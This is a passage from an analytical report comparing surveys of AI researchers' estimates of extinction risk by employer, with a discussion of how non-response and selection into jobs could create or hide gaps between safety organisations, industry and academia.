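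The groups also had different relationships with the organisers. Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted the events that the first two groups attended. The response rates were 65% for the AGI participants and 49% for the philosophers, compared with 29% for the top authors and 10% for the Greek researchers. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them by personal email, and three answered. The paper compares these three people's dates for HLMI with those of their groups, but not their estimates of catastrophe, so this check can't show whether people who thought the risk was low were less likely to reply.

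### The surveys side by side

| Date | Population | Event | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AGI conference participants | Existential catastrophe, if HLMI exists | None | 72 | Not given | 24% |
| 2012–13 | Philosophy of AI conference participants | Same | None | 43 | Not given | 18% |
| 2012–13 | Most cited AI authors | Same | None | 29 | Not given | 8% |
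| 2012–13 | Greek AI association | Same | None | 26 | Not given | 6% |
| Aug 2020 | Safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | Up to 75 | 10% | 23% |
| Aug 2020 | Same | Same | 50 years | Up to 75 | 5% | 12% |
| May 2021 | Researchers on long-term AI risk | Future drastically worse from too little technical safety research | None | 43 | 20% | 30% |
| May 2021 | Same | Future drastically worse because AI doesn't do what its operators intended | None | 43 | 30% | 40% |
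| 2022 | ESPAI | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | None | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | ESPAI | Same, from inability to control AI | None | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | ESPAI | Same, from AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | ESPAI | Same, from AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Dec 2024 | ESPAI | Same, from AI advances | None | Part of 1,489 | 10% | 18.3% |
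| Feb 2026 | Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34.1% |

The size of the gap depends heavily on which rows a reader compares. Safety researchers in 2020 had the same median as the ESPAI respondents who were asked about loss of control in 2022, and their means were close, at 23% for the safety researchers and 20.5% for the ESPAI respondents. On Bensinger's second question, the median for safety researchers is three times as high as in that ESPAI row. The Summit median is two and a half times the December 2024 ESPAI median and five times the 2023 figure that newspapers and campaigners often quote.

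Several things besides employer could affect these figures. The surveys asked about different events, from extinction to a disappointing future. Time limits affect at least some respondents' answers, since a 50-year limit halved the median in the survey by Clarke and colleagues. The Summit survey also came 14 months after ESPAI's latest round, and AI progressed rapidly in between. ESPAI's mean on the general question had risen by about two points in the previous year. If opinion continued to move at that pace, the delay would explain two or three points of the 16-point gap between the means. It could explain more if recent events raised researchers' estimates faster.

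The surveys also reached people at different stages of their careers. The Summit is for leaders, while anyone, including doctoral students, could receive an ESPAI invitation if they had a recent paper at one of six venues. Many safety researchers work on policy or strategy and wouldn't publish at those venues. According to Portfolio, ESPAI's organisers believe that frontier companies are under-represented too, because they now publish less at those venues. Comparing ESPAI with the Summit therefore doesn't compare frontier companies with safety organisations.

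People interested in AI risk can give high estimates even if they don't work for a safety organisation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard, using a question adapted from ESPAI's. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, well above the Summit's figures. The paper attributes the difference from ESPAI mainly to the self-selected audience, and also to changes in the wording, the use of answer bands and the time between the surveys. Given a median of about 50% among people who chose to attend a talk, a median of 25% among people who chose a career in the field is not very surprising.

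People at the Summit gave much higher estimates of the chance of a catastrophe than machine learning authors did, and differences in timing and wording probably don't account for all of the gap. But the surveys don't show how far apart the two professions are. Measuring that would require asking both groups the same question at the same time, with each group drawn from a defined sampling frame (the list of people from which a survey takes its invitations). The Summit survey drew only on the event's guest list. ESPAI does have a sampling frame, with nearly 20,000 email addresses in 2024, but only about 10% of invitations led to a response.

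### How much do safety researchers disagree with each other?

The standard deviation of the Summit answers is 24 points, about the same as in ESPAI's 2023 round and 1.5 times the gap between the Summit and ESPAI means. Nine of the 59 attendees put the risk at 70% or more, while at least a quarter put it at 14% or less. Judging by the quartiles, a randomly chosen attendee would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen machine learning author roughly three times out of four.

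The earlier surveys had even more extreme answers. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey by Clarke and colleagues, reports individual estimates from 0.1% to 100%. Answers to Bensinger's second question ranged from 2% to 98%. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disaster like the one in his first question above 10%. Among the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 58% did. Bensinger had overestimated how many of these researchers shared his concern, even though he worked in the field and knew many of them.

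Safety researchers also disagree about what the catastrophe would be, so two who both put the risk at 10% may be worried about quite different things. Clarke and colleagues asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The scenarios included a single hostile superintelligence, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and almost everyone gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The median respondent put half of the probability on the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals.

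Many respondents had little confidence in their own estimates. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, the median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one would be about a fair die). A CHAI researcher who gave Bensinger estimates of 68% and 63% said that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily move them by tens of percentage points.

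## What do wider expert panels show when split by sector?

Researchers at universities trust companies to develop AI responsibly much less than researchers at companies do. This is by far the largest sector difference reported from four large panels of AI experts. Forecasts of AI progress barely differ by sector, and researchers in industry and academia seem about equally likely to name existential risk as their main worry. These comparisons concern trust, worries and technological progress, so they are only indirectly relevant to the extinction question.

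### Trust in companies and regulators

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. The researchers invited authors and presenters from 21 conferences on subjects ranging from technical research to business, policy and ethics, and ran the survey from August to October 2024. The report compares experts at colleges or universities with those at private companies. Too few respondents worked at nonprofits, in government or for themselves to form separate groups, so any staff of nonprofit safety organisations count only towards the overall figures.

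| Share of AI experts who | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Have little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| Have little or no confidence that the US government will regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 61% | 50% |
| Think they have little or no control over whether it is | 47% | 46% |

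If about 700 of the respondents worked at universities and 250 at companies, the 95% margin of error for each difference would be about seven points. The 21-point gap in confidence in companies is three times that. The gap in confidence in government is barely larger than the margin, and McClain and colleagues describe the two groups as similar on this question.

The big gap appeared on the question where company staff were partly judging their own employers. Their answers could reflect loyalty, or familiarity with safeguards that outsiders don't see. University researchers may also be too harsh on companies that outbid them for staff and computing power. Still, 39% of company experts had little or no confidence in companies. In a follow-up interview, one of them doubted that responsibility has much influence on what companies pursue and how quickly they release it.

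Gender could account for part of these gaps. Among the experts, 67% of women and 54% of men wanted more control over AI in their lives, a slightly larger gap than the one between sectors. Men were also more likely to say AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years (63%, compared with 36% of women). If the company group has a larger share of men than the university group, it would look more relaxed about AI even if employer made no difference.

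An expert might distrust companies because of how they handle personal data, or because their hiring software discriminates, and still put the chance of extinction near zero.

### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey with an open question, which let researchers choose whether to mention extinction. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 researchers whose AI papers were in a preprint archive, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 77% said they worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23% worked in industry or the public sector.

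The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The team sorted each answer by hand into up to three of 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

That last figure depends on how the coders defined the category. They used separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Some of these outcomes would count under ESPAI's extinction question. All five categories together come to 12% at most, so a large majority of researchers were most worried about something else.

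Karanam, the team's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk "remained consistent between researchers from academia and industry". The post gives no figure for either group. Only about 125 people named existential risk, so the survey could easily miss a moderate difference. If 800 of those who answered worked in industry and the rest in academia, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.4 points. The survey could then fail to detect a difference between 3.7% in academia and 2.3% in industry, although the academics would be 60% more likely to name existential risk.

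O'Donovan and colleagues did find sector differences on other worries:

- Hype worried 7% of researchers in firms and 4% of the others.
- Jobs worried 9% in firms and 7% elsewhere, a gap small enough to be chance.
- Environmental harm worried 2% of researchers at universities and research organisations, and almost nobody in firms.

Researchers in firms were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Loyalty to their employers could explain this result and the one on the environment, but it doesn't seem to explain the one on hype, which companies are often accused of spreading. However, the hype category is ambiguous, since one answer in it complains that people overhype AI "or else see it as an evil in and of itself". Some of the industry researchers who worry about hype may be objecting to exaggerated fears.

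Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers to several other questions. For example, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their work. The two groups were also about equally likely to agree that most people don't understand AI's potential risks.

Respondents' concern about existential risk varied more clearly with their views about AGI than with their employer. Among those who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% gave existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

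### Forecasts of AI progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has the most careful record of where its members work. Members report their main affiliation when they join, and the organisers use it to update the category they were recruited under. A well-cited computer scientist who has moved to an AI company therefore counts as industry. In the panel's first three surveys, in 2025, 339 experts gave forecasts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. The organisers pay prizes for accuracy, which gives panelists a reason to report what they believe.

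*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compares these groups on 14 questions about AI progress, such as how well AI will do on a hard mathematics test and what share of taxi rides will be driverless. Most questions asked for several dates and percentiles, which gave 68 forecasts to compare. Four groups make six pairs, so the organisers ran 408 comparisons, of which 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. The number could easily differ from 20 without any real disagreement, because someone who gives a high forecast for 2027 will usually give a high one for 2030 too. The paper concludes that the groups largely predict similar futures, and questions the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster progress than others.

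The paper measures gaps with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random member of one group gives a higher forecast than a random member of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. For two groups of 76, the gap must reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant. The gap between experts and the general public, which the paper treats as one of its main findings, was 0.16 on average. On any single question, the comparison of industry with computer scientists would therefore miss a gap that large more often than not.

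But industry staff can't have consistently differed from everyone else by that much. Industry appears in 204 of the 408 comparisons, and with a consistent gap of 0.16, roughly 60 to 80 of those should have been significant, about twice as many as were significant across all the groups. Industry staff could still differ slightly in general, or by a lot on a few questions.

The panel's industry group is also mixed, with only 20 of its 76 members working at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the experts the organisers originally sought to recruit but 8% of those who answered. Still, the comparison suggests that company executives are a poor guide to opinion in the industry. The paper quotes company leaders who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, whereas the average panelist gave the scenario of rapid progress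 by 2030 a 23% chance. If most of the industry members had shared their leaders' expectations, their forecasts would have differed noticeably from those of the other groups.

Staff of AI safety organisations are even harder to pick out because they are in the policy group. That group includes both the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and general think tanks such as Brookings. If the safety staff had unusual views, these could easily be lost in the group's combined results.

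The panel's survey of April and May 2026 asked broader questions about AI's effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, almost the same as the 56% in Pew's survey. The post doesn't separate the experts by sector, so it doesn't show whether industry members were more hopeful than academics.

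### Estimates of severe harm

The Delphi study of 272 experts covered catastrophic harm, which is closer to extinction. For each of 24 risks, panelists with relevant expertise divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was in the five years to late 2030. Assuming no new measures against the risks, the average probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures, both fell to 12%.

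The panelists come from several sectors, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives these averages only for the panel as a whole. The paper's many results by sector show which parts of the economy the experts consider vulnerable, such as finance and national security, not how answers differ by where the experts work.

The study's data are public, so anyone could compare the experts by employer if the files include affiliations, but the comparison would be imprecise. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval around the panel's average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. If a quarter of the people who rated that risk worked in industry, the margin of error for the difference between them and the rest would be about 11 percentage points, half the panel's average.

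The rounds of revision would also tend to shrink any gap between sectors, so the first-round answers, from September 2025, would be better for this comparison than the final ones. The answers about responsibility would be particularly interesting to compare. The panel as a whole held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks. If company staff assigned less of that responsibility to developers, the difference would closely parallel the gap in trust in Pew's survey.

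An older exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (published in 2023), compared specialists in AI and other threats with superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting contests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts the tournament's estimate of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. It also cites the tournament as evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Employer isn't an obvious explanation for this difference.

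A good forecasting record on other subjects didn't guarantee accuracy about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that both the specialists and the superforecasters in the tournament significantly underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025. The two groups now mostly agree about progress. In the panel's 2025 surveys, superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of forecasts and pointed to slower progress in 26%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by spring 2026 the superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. These results don't show whether the two groups now agree about extinction.

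### Why the results can't be pooled

These surveys can't be combined into one estimate of how much employer matters, because the probability of extinction, the probability of severe harm by 2030, a person's main worry and her trust in companies are different quantities. An engineer could consistently give extinction a 5% chance and a disaster costing over $100 billion by 2030 a 30% chance, worry most about misinformation because it is already happening, and trust her own employer completely. She would seem more or less concerned about AI depending on which question she was asked.

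The UCL survey doesn't contradict ESPAI, although O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as a corrective to the focus on long-term risks. Half of the researchers in a survey could put the chance of extinction at 5% or more without any of them naming it as their main worry. Worry and estimated severity also diverged within the Delphi panel. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 when members chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth for severity. Part of that difference may arise because only people with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity.

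Researchers who name one risk as their main worry also can't name another, though they could rate both as likely. If industry researchers become more worried about hype, fewer of them will name extinction, even if they consider it as likely as academics do.

Estimates of "catastrophe" by the same date can also differ widely. For 18 of its 24 risks, the Delphi panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, including the one from 2022, gave estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same year. One reason is that the Delphi panel could count a million deaths as a catastrophe, while the 2022 tournament set the threshold at about 800 million.

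The answer format adds to the problem. In an experiment from the report on the 2022 tournament, showing people the odds of rare events first lowered their estimates by far more than any employer gap in these surveys. The Delphi panel's format may instead raise estimates. Someone with no idea how severe a risk is might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest averages in the study.

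Employer could also affect these quantities in different ways. A person who has tested an unreleased model may have learned a lot about the next few years but very little about the rest of the century, so her job could change her forecast for 2030 without changing her estimate of extinction risk. Her pay depends directly on the reputation of AI companies, which Pew asked about in its trust question. A large effect on one answer therefore gives little reason to expect a large effect on another.

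### Which patterns recur?

Industry and academic researchers gave similar answers in both surveys that compared them on existential risk. Their medians on ESPAI's extinction question were equal, and in the UCL survey they were about equally likely to name existential risk as their main worry. The surveys measured different things, and neither result is precise enough to rule out a moderate difference. ESPAI asked about extinction directly, but the UCL survey didn't suggest the risk to respondents, so the direct question probably doesn't explain the similarity.

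People in industry also seem somewhat more comfortable with AI in general. They gave slightly higher probabilities to good outcomes in ESPAI, were more likely to tell the UCL team that the public worries too much, and were less likely to tell Pew that they wanted more control over AI in their lives. These differences are modest or of unclear size, and gender or region could partly explain them.

The evidence on AI progress is less consistent. LEAP found no clear differences between sectors, while the small set of interviews by Field and colleagues did. But those interviews treated frontier staff as a separate group, whereas LEAP combined them with the rest of the industry.

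Only Pew's survey shows the large gap in trust, and no other panel published a comparison on the same question. The gap is too big to be sampling error, but it describes experts in one country in 2024. The differences over hype and the environment also come from a single survey, which asked about many categories of worry.

None of these panels has a separate group for AI safety organisations, so they can't confirm or refute the higher estimates found in surveys of safety researchers.

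## Could selection produce the differences?

Selection could easily produce the gap between AI safety organisations and other machine learning researchers, even if no employer changed anyone's mind. It could also hide a gap between industry and academia. A survey's results depend on who is invited, who answers, and who chose to work where, and people's views about risk can affect all three. The choice of employer probably matters most for the safety organisations, but there is hardly any data on it.

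### Who is on the list

ESPAI draws its sample from people who published the year before at one of five conferences or in one journal. The choice among these venues seems to make little difference. The 2023 round added four venues, and Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect on opinion.

All six venues mainly publish technical work, though. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list omits FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there might give lower estimates of extinction risk, since some who study discrimination or privacy see concern about extinction as a distraction from present harms. If they do, and most of them are academics, adding them would lower the academic figures and leave the industry ones about the same.

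A bigger problem for comparing employers is that ESPAI probably includes too few frontier company staff, as its organisers acknowledge in Portfolio's account of the 2024 round. If one in twenty industry respondents worked at a frontier company and gave estimates 20 points lower than the others, they would lower the industry mean by one point, which is too little for the survey to detect. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about frontier companies from ESPAI's industry figures.

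Selection also happens within each company, because researchers are invited only if they publish. Those who answer therefore probably do work similar to academics', which could make industry and academia look more alike than they are. And if a company keeps its most valuable methods secret but lets its safety team publish, safety researchers will be over-represented among the few staff invited.

Other surveys select people more directly for their interest in risk. The Delphi study defined experts as people with knowledge or experience of "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms" from AI. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one way to qualify was two years in a relevant role. Work at an AI research lab counted, but a university post counted only if it focused on AI governance or risk. Comparing academics with lab staff in this panel might therefore mean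 comparing academics who specialise in risk with a broader group of lab staff.

Palisade Research found the lab employees for its filmed interviews through its own contacts. According to SMARTmania, the organisers acknowledge that the people who agreed were mostly those with something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. They had published 12 of the 22 interviews when SMARTmania reported this. The interviews show how some lab employees think about risk, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

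### Who answers

| Survey | People invited | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | About 550 | 170 | 31% |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 135 | 75 | 56% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | About 117 | 44 | 38% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| UCL survey, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 analysed | 4% |
| ESPAI, 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |
| Delphi study, two tracked channels | 826 | 163 | 20% |

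The ESPAI figure for 2023 counts only working email addresses. The organisers later removed 472 of the 2,052 respondents (23%) from the 2024 survey because they had invited them by mistake. If a similar share of all invitations were mistakes, the response rate among intended recipients was still about 10%.

These rates aren't unusual. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a normal response rate can still allow a lot of non-response bias, which occurs when people who answer hold different views from those who don't. In 2023, 58% of ESPAI respondents, or about 9% of everyone invited, gave "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI a probability of at least 5%. Without assumptions about the 85% who didn't respond, the share among all invitees could be anywhere from 9%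 to 94%.

ESPAI's organisers tried to reduce the bias in advance. They wrote to each author individually, offered $50 and sent several reminders. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to open it.

The survey team also looked for signs of bias afterwards. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page. Around 15% of the people who opened the questions left without answering any. They could have seen only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all of them had left because they thought the risk was negligible, which is very unlikely, counting them would reduce the share who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance from 58% to 49%, putting the median just below 5%.

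AI safety researchers may have been especially keen to take part. AI Impacts thinks so, and says a handful of people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have done so. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5% on the extinction question, which an influx of committed safety researchers is unlikely to explain.

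In 2022 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, sent survey invitations under several affiliations and logos, including Oxford and MIRI. Each logo had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders, which suggests that MIRI's reputation didn't attract many worried people. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and sent each version to few people.

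Women were about 66% as likely to respond as invitees in general, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Only about one in ten invitees was a woman, so their lower response rate has little effect on the average. If women's estimates were ten points lower than men's, weighting women by their share of invitees would lower the overall mean by about a third of a point. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond and had a higher median on the extinction question, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimates.

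### Was there a check by employer?

AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares response by gender and region but not by employer, although the survey team had looked up where samples of respondents and non-respondents worked. A response rate by employer would help to estimate how many industry researchers are missing from the sample, but not whether their views differ from those of the industry researchers who answered. If half as many industry researchers respond, the group's average stays the same unless worried and unworried people respond at different rates. To find out whether they do, the organisers would need estimates from people who ignored the invitation.

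AI Impacts uses employer in one argument against non-response bias. Some people might respond because they recognise the organisers and share their concerns. This would presumably happen more often in industry than in academia, yet both groups had a median of at least 5%. The argument counts against recognition explaining the whole result, but it is a much weaker defence of the employer comparison. If recognition did attract worried people in industry, the industry figures would be too high, and the equal medians could hide a lower typical estimate among industry researchers in general.

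Readers have also suggested weighting the answers, which means counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, suggests this but predicts only small changes. Weighting by employer would correct the proportion of industry researchers in the overall result but not the industry average, since the extra weight would go to the industry researchers who had already answered.

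AI Impacts says it is highly implausible that the median was 5% because researchers strongly motivated by concern about AI risk were disproportionately likely to participate. That seems right, but more ordinary differences in willingness to respond could still matter. Suppose half of all invitees would put the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes at 5% or more. If 17.4% of them responded and 12.6% of the others did, the overall response rate would be 15%, and 58% of respondents would give at least 5%, as in the actual survey. Selection would have to be much stronger for the true median to be 1%. The lower quartile in the 2024 round was 1%, so people with estimates above 1% might have to respond up to three times as often as the rest.

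*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Critics of ESPAI usually worry that it has too many pessimists. Both concerns could be right, because enthusiasm for AI can go together with worry about it, as it did among the AGI conference participants whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed.

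### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and wanted funding for research to assess each risk and benefit.

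Part of this objection is that answers to the HLMI question assume HLMI exists, so they aren't estimates of the total risk. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing, and an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance if it does, puts the combined chance at 5%. The three versions of the extinction question don't contain this assumption, so a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer 0% to those.

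Dietterich's refusal also shows how opinions can affect who responds. Although the invitation was vague, he looked at the questions and said they had the same slant as in previous years. If researchers who think the risk is small tend to refuse for this reason, the published estimates are too high. But a researcher can dislike the questions without thinking the risk is small, and some critics take part anyway. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

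Mitchell also ignored an invitation, because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that the survey therefore attracts junior people, who get less email, and people who want to be heard. This selection could affect a comparison by employer if seniority is related to estimates of risk and the mix of junior and senior respondents differs between companies and universities. A company with few doctoral students, for example, might have older respondents.

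The critics connect the framing to the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which both support effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs about AI risk are more varied than people think, and that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. She also thinks it is worth having at least one survey that asks whether AI researchers see an existential risk.

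AI Impacts adds that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments to reduce non-response bias and then reintroduce the bias out of obligation to funders, though it concedes that an organisation might do so if it only wanted to look unbiased. The best evidence against a deliberate slant is probably that the survey team wrote to every author it could reach and didn't choose whom to invite by their views. This is a weaker answer to Dietterich, because researchers can refuse a survey they consider slanted, whatever its writers intended.

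### How uneven response creates a gap

Take two groups of researchers with identical views. In each group, 30% of members put the risk at 20%, and the other 70% put it at 2%. The true mean is the same in both:

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

In the first group, everyone is equally likely to respond, so the survey finds a mean of about 7.4%. In the second, worried members respond at a rate of 20% and the rest at 10%. From every 100 members of the second group, the survey gets six answers of 20% and seven answers of 2%. Their mean is

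(6 × 20% + 7 × 2%) / 13 ≈ 10.3%

The survey shows a gap of 2.9 points between two groups that agree completely. That equals the margin of error for comparing industry and academia on the 2023 extinction question, if a quarter of respondents worked in industry. So a twofold difference in willingness to respond, within only one group, could create or conceal a gap about as large as the smallest one the 2023 survey could reliably detect. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the organisers would collect more answers in the same wrong proportions.

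Selection may not show up in response rates either. The second group has an overall response rate of 13%. If the first group also responds at 13%, comparing response rates by employer would show no difference.

Selection affects the medians less here. Worried people give 6 of the 13 answers in the second group, so its median is still 2%, the same as in the first. But if worried members were three times as likely to respond as the others, they would give more than half of the answers, and the median would rise from 2% to 20%.

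Over-representation of worried people probably isn't the main reason for safety researchers' high estimates. The surveys by Clarke and colleagues and by Bensinger had much higher response rates than ESPAI, which left less room for worried people to be over-represented. If worried people are more willing to answer in every survey, ESPAI's figures may well be inflated more than the safety researchers' figures, which would make the published gap too small.

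Among Müller and Bostrom's four groups, the mean estimate of catastrophe rose with the response rate, from the Greek association up to the AGI conferences. Chance alone would put four groups in this exact order one time in 24. Non-response bias within each group would tend to inflate the estimates most where few people answered, but those groups gave the lowest estimates. A better explanation is that people who care about the long-term future of AI are more likely to attend AGI conferences, to answer a survey about it and to think the stakes are high.

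### Who works where

Selection into employment would affect the results even if everyone answered the survey. People choose, are hired by or leave an employer partly because of views they already hold. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a much stronger reason to apply to a safety organisation than someone who dismisses the idea, and a nonprofit with a mission would rather hire someone who believes in it.

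Imagine 1,000 researchers. Of these, 150 put the risk at 30% and 850 put it at 4%, so the overall mean is 7.9%. Now 10% of the worried researchers join safety organisations, along with 0.5% of the others. On average, that is 15 worried people and 4.25 of the rest. The mean among those who join is

(15 × 30% + 4.25 × 4%) / 19.25 ≈ 24%

The mean among everyone else is about 7.6%. A survey of both groups would find that safety staff give estimates three times as high on average, even though nobody changed their mind and everyone answered honestly.

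Because so few people join safety organisations, the average among those who don't is almost the same as the whole group's was before. Most worried researchers, 135 out of 150 in this example, don't join. Safety organisations can therefore have a high average even when far more worried people are outside them than inside.

The result depends on how much more likely worried researchers are to join. In the example they are 20 times as likely, which may be too high. If they were five times as likely, the people who joined would give an average estimate of about 16%, still twice the average for everyone else.

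With the real figures, weak selection is enough to match the medians. The Summit attendees had a median of 25%, and 26% of machine learning authors in ESPAI's 2024 round gave 25% or more. If people with estimates that high were about 2.8 times as likely as other authors to end up in a sample, they would make up half of it, and its median would be about 25%. Several smaller effects could combine to produce roughly that factor. If these people were 1.4 times as likely to take a job in the field, to be invited once they had it, and to answer once invited, the combined factor would be 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7.

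This simple version predicts too many very low answers, though. It would put about ten people with estimates of 1% or less among the 59 at the Summit, but there were none. To fit the real answers, people who estimated 1% would have to be much less likely to attend than people who estimated 10%, which is easy to believe of an event for leaders of work on existential risk.

The published results of these surveys don't include respondents' reasons for choosing their employers or their views on risk before they were hired. Journalists' accounts suggest that people with similar views are concentrated in the same organisations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the nonprofits that now dominate the term "AI safety" as a small circle that primarily fears existential risk. As an example, it cites the marriage of two of the circle's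 most influential members, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano. In a field this small, many people probably find jobs through acquaintances who already share their views. But friends and colleagues could also change a person's views after she is hired, so the circle's closeness doesn't show that selection is at work.

### People who leave, and people who stay

Departures could lower a company's average in the same way. Suppose a company starts with the same 1,000 researchers, and half of the worried ones leave, along with a tenth of the others. The 160 who leave have a mean estimate of about 16%, and the 840 who remain have a mean of 6.3%, only 1.6 points below the original 7.9%. A survey as large as ESPAI's 2023 round would probably miss this change, but anyone who interviewed only the people who left would get a very alarming impression of the company.

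Some people do make this kind of move. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, was a researcher at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence. In a comparison by employer, his estimate would have been grouped with the companies before he left and with the safety organisations afterwards.

But people don't choose where to work based only on their estimate of the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that when Coxon resigned over the risk, Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone but stayed at Anthropic. In Palisade's interviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at no less than 10%, which he finds absurdly high. He said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought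 AI development needs real government oversight.

These people seem to disagree at least as much about where they can do the most good as about the size of the risk. Someone who believes a frontier company will build dangerous systems anyway may want to work there, while someone who believes her work speeds up the race may want to leave. Because of how Palisade found its participants, the interviews can't show how common each attitude is. A person who stays for the money could also sincerely believe that she is reducing the risk.

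Worry about AI can therefore bring people into frontier companies as well as drive them out. If the company in the example hires 50 safety researchers who put the risk at 30%, its mean rises from 6.3% back to about 7.7%. Someone comparing only the averages from before and after would see almost no change, although 160 people had left and the most worried staff were now concentrated in the safety team.

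## Could the differences come from knowledge of AI risk arguments?

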